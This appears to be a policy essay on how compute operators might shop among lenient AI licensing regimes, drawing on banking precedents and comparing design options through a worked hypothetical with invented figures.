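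Electricity limits where operators can go. American AI data centers may need up to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Epoch AI estimates that this is about 5 percent of the power generated in the United States, but would be 25 percent of the power generated in Japan, 50 percent in France and 90 percent in Britain. BCCI could be based in Luxembourg, and Malta can license crypto exchanges for all of Europe, because a bank or an exchange needs little more than an office there. Neither country could power a large share of the AI industry, so a tiny state is unlikely to become a major haven for compute operators, though it could host one or two sites.

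Inside the United States, the need for electricity may encourage operators to shop among states. Companies plan their biggest sites in states such as Texas because Texas has natural gas and, in Epoch AI's words, less "red tape". Texas has 15 of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. Operators would have few good alternatives if the states with the most power set strict rules, but they could get power and light supervision in the same place if those states set lax ones.

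Some customers may prefer a strict supervisor, because a developer that rents chips puts its model on someone else's machines, and theft of the model could be ruinous. Scott argued that firms would avoid a supervisor with a reputation for weakness, and his argument works better here than it did for insured depositors. But the developer wants to protect its own secrets, so it may well prefer a supervisor that is strict about security and pays little attention to what the model can do. Heim and colleagues also warned that closer oversight could make it harder for American operators to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. There is little evidence of how much any customer would pay for a trusted location.

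### Which banking findings apply?

The findings about incentives carry over best, because they do not depend on what the supervised firm does. The measured effects carry over worst:

| Finding about banks | Does it apply to compute? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A threat to leave is credible if leaving is cheap and the new supervisor would not impose the same order | Directly, except for a running data center whose site fixes its supervisor | It follows from the costs alone |
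| A state can spread a lax rule if other states must accept it | Directly | As with credit cards, the harm can fall elsewhere |
| A new supervisor may miss what the old one knew | Directly | Any handover carries this risk |
| An agency may go easy on a firm that provides much of its income | By analogy | The income could be more concentrated, but the OTS record never proved that fees were the motive |
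| State examiners are more lenient when the local economy is weak | By analogy | States want the investment, but many voters oppose data centers |
| Switching charters cuts a bank's chance of a poor rating by a certain amount | Not at all | The estimates come from small banks on a shared rating scale |
| Small differences in fees lead firms to switch | Not at all | Fees are trivial beside the cost of a data center |

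### Is there anything to shop for?

No American law appears to require a compute licence, so nobody has shopped for one, and any claim about how operators would behave should be treated as a forecast. The lack of evidence is a weaker reason to ignore the risk that operators will seek out lenient rules, because firms can exploit differences between rules without a licence, as Chinese companies did by renting chips in Southeast Asia.

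The first government to require a licence would also compete with every government that did not. Heim and colleagues thought their scheme would succeed only if many countries adopted it, since AI work might otherwise move to places with less oversight. Congress had a similar problem with the first national bank charters until it taxed state bank notes.

It is harder to take away firms' choice of regulator once they have built their businesses around it. Redford thought in the 1960s that Congress could end the dual banking system whenever it liked, but Congress still hasn't. AI companies are now choosing the states where they will train and run models for years. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, the largest planned data center in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. If licensing begins after that, Microsoft will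 have a large stake in whether Wisconsin or the federal government issues the licence.

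## Which licensing designs would limit competition in laxity?

No single design closes every route by which an operator could escape a supervisor it disliked. Banking has a precedent for each of the designs in this table, though some of the precedents are weak:

| Design | Route it closes | Banking precedent | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One licensor, or a supervisor assigned by rule | Changing supervisors | The end of the OTS; examiners who alternate by the calendar | Fair. Stricter supervisors replaced the OTS, but a single agency can also be lax |
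| A federal floor that states may exceed | Weaker written rules | The single reserve requirement of 1980 | Good for written rules, poor for examiners' judgment |
| Funding that does not depend on who holds whose licence | Threatening an agency's budget | Hawke's plan of 2000, which never took effect | Mixed. Fees led to price cuts, but nobody has shown that they caused leniency |
| A bar on switching, and a record that follows the operator | Leaving to escape an order | The 2009 statement and section 612 | Fair. The problem was real, but nobody seems to have measured the remedy |
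| A second supervisor with power to act | Relying on one lenient agency | Alternating examinations; the FDIC's back-up power | The best. Federal examiners rated the same banks more strictly |
| Counting linked sites and affiliates together | Splitting a business to stay under a limit | Federal Reserve supervision of companies that own banks | Thin, and mostly from individual cases |
| Jurisdiction by ultimate parent or market served | Moving a site or an office | The 1991 law on foreign banks | Thin. It follows from the incentives, but nobody has measured it |
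| Conditions on chip supply | Operating without a licence | Deposit insurance | Good for banks, which nearly all need insurance. Weaker for operators that already have chips |
| A comparability test for foreign licences | Using a lax country's licence | The 1991 law on foreign banks | Thin. The cases show the danger better than they show the cure |

Most of the AI proposals from 2025 and 2026 concern developers who train models. Few would license data centers, so applying them to compute operators requires some inference.

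### Taking away the choice

A firm cannot choose the more lenient of two supervisors if there is only one. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes something close to this for AI developers. It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Any developer with a model trained on 10²⁶ or more operations would have to join the AI body. A developer could appeal a ruling it disliked, but it could not resign and join a rival body. The federal supervisor could also designate companies "plainly structured to evade the rules".

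Google published a framework along the same lines in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a similar body in July. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator modeled on FINRA. Others want a new government agency. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set one up.

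A single licensor also makes better use of scarce staff. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, which few state agencies could afford. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the Illinois government had only a small fraction of Washington's capacity to run a complicated program for out-of-state technology companies.

Several licensors can also coexist if a rule assigns each firm a supervisor instead of letting the firm choose. The rule should depend on something that is expensive to change. Google came under Irish supervision in European data protection law by giving its Irish company more authority, which it did at little expense. The site of a finished data center is a better basis, although an operator would still choose its supervisor when it chose where to build.

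The EU's AI Act creates a new choice of this kind by providing for national "regulatory sandboxes", in which a company develops or tests an AI system under an authority's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that companies will exploit perceived differences between the sandboxes, so that some attract far more interest than others. It recommends that member states coordinate through the AI Board, on which they all sit. The prediction seems reasonable, but it is based on how companies behave in other fields, not on any record of them shopping among sandboxes.

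### A floor, and who enforces it

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes several ways Congress has divided authority between the federal government and the states. Two of them could suit compute licensing.

One design comes from nutrition labeling. In the late 1980s many states were considering their own labeling rules, and food companies asked Congress to override them. Congress wrote tough national rules that the states could enforce but not change. This ends competition over the content of the rules without leaving enforcement to a single agency that might neglect it.

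Another design comes from car exhaust rules. California set the first limits in the early 1960s. When New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered their own, carmakers asked for a national standard. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules but let California apply for permission to be stricter, so carmakers had to meet at most two standards. A compute law could similarly set a national minimum and one approved stricter version, which any state could adopt. That would answer much of the industry's complaint about conflicting state rules, though it would remove the variety that some states want.

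A national minimum standard has to be specific to do much to limit competition in laxity. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's transparency law by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices in brief, general terms. The law gives officials no realistic way to demand more. If several states issued compute licences under a vague national minimum, an operator could look for the state that accepted the least detailed document.

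A floor could also cover supervision, as the 1991 banking law did. A compute law could require every licensor to inspect each large site once a year, publish how many problems it found, and act on serious ones within a fixed time. A timid examiner could still be lenient, but would have fewer ways to do so unnoticed. Outsiders might still learn little from the published counts, because there are so few large sites.

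### Money that does not follow the licence

Thomas would fund his proposed regulator with a charge on compute providers, which they would pass on to their customers. He favors this because everyone who uses AI on American computers would contribute, including users of foreign models, and because no single developer would have much influence over the budget. The law would set a minimum and maximum for the charge, as a share of spending on compute.

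If spending were $400 billion a year, a 0.05 percent charge would raise $200 million, enough for 200 engineers at $1 million each if the regulator spent it on nothing else. An operator in a dispute with the regulator would still owe the charge, so its threat to leave would endanger the budget only if it moved its computers out of the country.

The charge would have to cover chips that a company uses itself. Otherwise Meta, which has mostly used its computers for its own work, might owe little. Heim and colleagues saw the same problem in their scheme for compute providers and argued that an AI company should not be able to escape the rules by classing its use as internal.

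Under this funding, the regulator's income would still rise with spending on compute, so it would lose money if strict rules slowed construction. An agency with no fees to lose can also propose lenient penalties, as the Irish data regulator did. Separating fees from licences removes a motive for laxity that banking regulators certainly had, but that motive may not have been the main one.

Fees also matter when private firms do the checking. In Illinois, developers pay the auditors, and Bullock expects the auditors to compete over who causes their customers the least trouble. He prefers the June 2026 House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, because it would let a federal agency license auditors, revoke their licences and write rules on conflicts of interest. A licensing design could go further by paying auditors from a pooled charge and having the agency assign them to developers.

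### Findings that the operator cannot leave behind

Section 612 still lets a bank switch charters when it only expects an enforcement order. A compute law could start its ban on switching earlier, on the day examiners open an inspection or give the operator their findings in writing. Either rule would have stopped Colonial from leaving the OCC while OCC examiners were preparing to downgrade it.

An early trigger gives examiners more power, which they could misuse. An agency that wanted to keep an operator could leave a minor finding open for years. A time limit would help. The bar on switching agencies might lapse after 180 days unless the agency had issued an order, and the operator could appeal to someone outside the agency in the meantime. An operator under an unreasonable supervisor would still have to wait up to six months to leave.

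The record also has to carry over when a data center is sold. Otherwise, a buyer with a new licence could inherit the problem without the finding. If the finding attached to both the company and the site, the buyer would take over the order, and the seller would keep its record if it built somewhere else. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would do something similar for federal emergency orders, but not for ordinary findings.

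*Who Can Say No?* (2026) raises the same issue for voluntary contracts between AI companies and outside supervisors. It warns that a company told to stop work worth years of effort could withdraw, restructure, or move the work to a jurisdiction the contract does not reach. It suggests that contracts should specify the consequences of each of these responses, but acknowledges that keeping an unwilling company under supervision would require a statute with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

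### A second supervisor that can act

Adding a second supervisor is the design with the best evidence, which comes from the alternating state and federal bank examinations. The stricter federal examiners mattered because they came whether or not the bank or the state wanted them. The FDIC could not do this at Washington Mutual, so a second compute supervisor would need access to everything the first one sees and the power to act without its permission.

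Thomas would give his federal supervisor most of these powers. The supervisor could ask the industry body for a rule by a deadline and write the rule itself if the answer was inadequate. It could also enforce rules directly against developers and punish the body for failing to enforce them. He expects the body to act first to keep control. He also argues that developers will want their rivals held to the rules, since some firm always gains from enforcing any standard. That may work where a rule burdens one developer more than another. When a rule burdens all of them heavily, they share an interest in weak enforcement.

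The July FRONTIER Act would instead make the Commerce Secretary's emergency power "the exclusive means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model" on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. If the Commerce Secretary did nothing, no other federal agency could step in on that ground. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophes, so Congress would need to reconcile the two bills if it passed both.

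With two supervisors, operators would have to host more inspections, and more officials would hold details of the operators' security. Each agency might also assume the other is watching, roughly as happened when the Bank of England left most of BCCI's supervision to Luxembourg. A law can reduce that risk by requiring the second agency to carry out its own inspections, as in the alternating bank examinations, instead of merely allowing it to intervene.

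### Sites, parents and customers

Any size limit gives a firm a reason to stay just under it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that thresholds based on training compute or parameter count "invite restructuring around the cutoff". A bill that Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced in June 2026 addresses this by counting connected sites together. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), it would require yearly environmental reports from any AI facility "or connected group" above 50 megawatts. Three connected sites of 40 megawatts each would count as 120 megawatts and have to report.

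Whether sites are counted together then depends on what "connected" means. Under the American rule on remote access, an operator can avoid the count by keeping its sites off a shared network. Counting every site with the same owner is harder to avoid, and it suits a licence better because weak security at one site is usually a sign of how the company runs the others. It would also cover companies whose small sites are unrelated.

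Banking still has a gap of this kind. Utah charters "industrial loan companies", which are full-service insured banks. According to Vixio's *Regulatory Influencer*, a company that owns one does not have to become a bank holding company, so it avoids Federal Reserve supervision. Supervisors can therefore examine the bank closely without anyone being responsible for the whole group. PayPal has applied for the Utah charter.

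A parent test closes that gap and also applies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, suggests that authority over American operators may be the US government's second most far-reaching way to influence AI development abroad, after export controls on chips. But 52 percent of the data centers it reviewed, measured by value, did not use an American operator. A strict American licence that applied worldwide would bind the operators of the other 48 percent, and their competitors could advertise that they were exempt. Host countries would also have claims over the buildings, so the US would probably have to negotiate with them.

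If jurisdiction depends on the market served, a firm can escape it only by giving up customers. The EU's AI Act applies to a company outside the Union if it intends people in the Union to use its system's output. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might get around AI rules, cites this as an attempt to prevent circumvention. It also notes that such laws can be hard to enforce at a distance, citing complaints from lawyers in Italy and South Korea that they cannot make American-hosted websites remove material about their citizens.

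*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* similarly predicts that a tax on data centers would push computing to other states or countries unless governments coordinate, whereas consumption is harder to move. For compute operators, though, the market test has a weakness, because a model trained in Brazil has no American users until training is finished. Regulators could check whether the data center had held an acceptable licence only when the model reached American users, and by then the operator would have finished the work that the licence was meant to control.

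### Chips and foreign licences

A government can make supervision a condition of something the firm needs, as it does with deposit insurance for banks. *Who Can Say No?* suggests that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers should refuse to deal with AI companies that have no supervisor. Heim and colleagues thought compute providers could refuse service to developers without a required licence. Thomas would bar cloud companies from offering a foreign developer's closed model until the body he proposes had certified the American version.

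These plans use the compute operator to control its customers. To control the operator, a government would have to attach the condition to the operator's chip purchases. A licence requirement for buyers of large numbers of advanced chips would apply to a new operator before it opened, and operators could not easily escape it by moving while the US controlled the supply. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* warns that foreign companies may eventually find substitutes. A stricter condition would give those companies more reason to look for substitutes.

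An episode in June 2026 shows how strong this kind of power is and how easily officials can improvise with it. Bullock recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Thomas reports that the government put similar pressure on OpenAI and lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime, with no due process for the company. A condition on chips would need published terms and a right of appeal. Otherwise, operators would bargain privately over the terms, which is another way to obtain lenient treatment.

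Google's framework proposes long-run reciprocity for foreign licences, with each country testing its own firms' models and accepting the others' approvals. Thomas calls this the durable solution. Reciprocity would avoid much duplicated testing, but it would put each country in charge of the companies whose jobs and taxes it most wants to keep. Malta and Ireland show the risk, since the trouble there arose from how one authority applied a shared law.

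A comparability test therefore has to cover supervision in practice as well as the written rules. The country accepting a foreign licence could inspect a few sites or retest a few models each year, and suspend recognition if the results were poor. That would cost money and cause diplomatic quarrels. Governments may also be tempted to call a friendly country's supervision comparable when it is not, or to withhold recognition as a bargaining tool in a trade dispute.

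### The case against closing every route

A single supervisor can be lax across an entire industry. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until safety worries, made worse by accidents in 1961 and 1966, led Congress to create a separate regulator. Until then, power companies and their neighbors could not turn to a more cautious licensor.

In a current dispute over bank charters, the lenient licensor, if there is one, is a federal agency, the OCC. *Why the OCC's Stablecoin Charter Push Is Illegal* (2026) argues that the OCC's trust charters let crypto firms avoid many of the safeguards that apply to insured banks, and reports that more than a dozen other applications are pending. State regulators told the OCC that its plan would leave consumers exposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fintech-Backed Trust Bank Plan Threatens Customers, States Warn* (2026).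 Banks that compete with these firms also object, so some of the criticism is commercially motivated.

A federal AI licensor would also be open to political pressure. Thomas points out that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so "the supervisor's posture will always track the party in power". He relies on a private board, whose members the president cannot remove, to provide some independence. Bullock's preferred framework would depend on the Commerce Department, whose Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about Megaspeed. The inquiry does not establish that they did, but it shows how much can depend on one official.

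States can act when the federal government does not, as California did over car exhaust. AI regulation seems to be following the same pattern. Bullock notes that the June federal draft copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's AI law. He strongly supports federal capacity and called the draft the best federal framework yet, but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would have blocked state laws on AI development far beyond the subjects it covered.

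Congress can override a strict state law, as it did when Vermont required labels on genetically modified food. Within a month of the law taking effect, Congress replaced it with a much weaker national rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Vermont's rule was poor, since experts broadly agreed that the food posed no extra risk. Stricter state rules are not always better, which is a fair argument against letting any state set a standard for the whole country.

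*Who Can Say No?* observes that oversight has fixed costs, which the largest laboratories absorb most easily. Two supervisors, yearly inspections and a complete ownership record would burden an operator with one site far more than they would Google. Exempting small operators would help them but would also create another threshold that firms could stay under to avoid oversight.

Some in the industry cite the danger of shopping to argue against having any rules. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will send AI development to places with minimal oversight. That warning barely applies to a finished data center, which is hard to move, and it is also a reason to adopt licensing designs that make leaving less useful.

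Closing these routes would not remove the competitive pressure between developers, either. An earlier Lawfare article blames competition among laboratories for a race to the bottom on safety and cites people who resigned over it. Companies under the same strict supervisor would still race each other to the limit of what it allowed.

The arguments for and against having several supervisors can be partly reconciled. The harm comes from letting firms move to a laxer supervisor, while much of the benefit comes from letting the public turn to a stricter one. A national minimum that several bodies can enforce, and that states may exceed, removes the firms' option and keeps the public's. It does less for a firm with an unreasonable supervisor, which would have to rely on appeals.

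### One operator under three regimes

Suppose an American company runs data centers in Ohio, Texas and Malaysia, and each state licenses the sites within it. Ohio's examiners have found that the company rents large blocks of chips in Ohio to customers it has not identified, and the finding is still open. Those customers bring in $50 million a year in profit, and all of them would leave rather than identify themselves. Customers who rent more than 1,000 chips each account for $30 million, and those who rent between 200 and 1,000 account for the rest. None has a Chinese parent, so the American rule on remote access does not apply. The Texas site has room for all of this work, and the Malaysian site has room for a third of the larger customers' work, worth $10 million.

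Under **free choice**, any state can issue a licence that every other state must honour, much as in the Heritage proposal, and Texas does not require operators to identify customers. The company spends $2 million on lawyers and obtains a Texas licence for its Ohio site. The chips and customers stay where they are, and the company keeps the whole $50 million a year. It may not even have to switch, because Ohio's examiners know what a Texas licence costs and may settle for a promise to do better.

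Suppose a federal floor requires operators to identify customers who rent more than 1,000 chips in the United States, and a switching bar prevents operators from replacing a state licence while a finding against them is open. Ohio sets its limit at 200 chips, and Texas keeps the federal one. A company with an open finding in Ohio cannot replace its licence there, so it moves its smaller customers' work over the network to its Texas site, which already has a Texas licence, and saves $20 million. The federal rule does not apply abroad, so the company also sends what it can of its larger customers' work to Malaysia and saves another $10 million.

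The bar kept the licence in Ohio, but the company could still serve its customers from Texas because its site there had spare capacity. Congress could strengthen the bar by applying the finding to the company's sites in other states, so that it could not serve from Texas the customers it had been told to identify in Ohio. Extending the minimum to American companies' foreign sites would also recover the $10 million. Once the finding closed, however, the company could serve the smaller customers from Texas again, because the minimum lets states set different rules above it. A larger customer might also divide its order among subsidiaries that rent 900 chips each, unless the law counted affiliates together.

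Under a single licensor with a parent test, one federal agency applies Ohio's limit of 200 chips to every site whose ultimate parent is American. The company gains nothing by moving work among its three sites. Its shareholders can still move the Malaysian site to a new parent company they own in Singapore. If the move costs $8 million and saves $10 million a year, they recover the cost in less than ten months. A test that also covered companies with the same shareholders would stop this. The remaining customers can still get chips by renting from an operator with no American owner, though the company then loses their business.

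In this third case, the company's best option is to persuade the agency to drop the finding. If that works, the company keeps all $50 million without moving anything, and Ohio no longer has examiners who could object.

| Regime | Profit the company can keep each year | How it does so |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | $50 million | Takes a Texas licence for the Ohio site |
| Federal floor with a switching bar | $30 million | Moves work to Texas and Malaysia |
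| Single licensor with a parent test, strict | $10 million | Gives the Malaysian site a new parent |
| Single licensor with a parent test, lenient | $50 million | Persuades one agency |

Let *p* be the chance that the single licensor drops the finding. On average, the company keeps 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) million dollars a year. When *p* is one half, this equals the $30 million it could keep under the floor. With these invented numbers, the single licensor does better than the floor only if it is more likely to keep the finding than to drop it.

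That comparison assumes somebody enforces the floor whatever the federal agency does. If the agency were the only enforcer and just as likely to give way, the company could move the larger customers to Texas too whenever the agency gave way, and would keep 50*p* + 30(1 − *p*) million. The single licensor would then do better at any *p* below 1. The floor therefore has an advantage only if a second enforcer, such as the state attorneys general whom the July FRONTIER Act would allow to sue developers, can act when the federal agency has decided not to.
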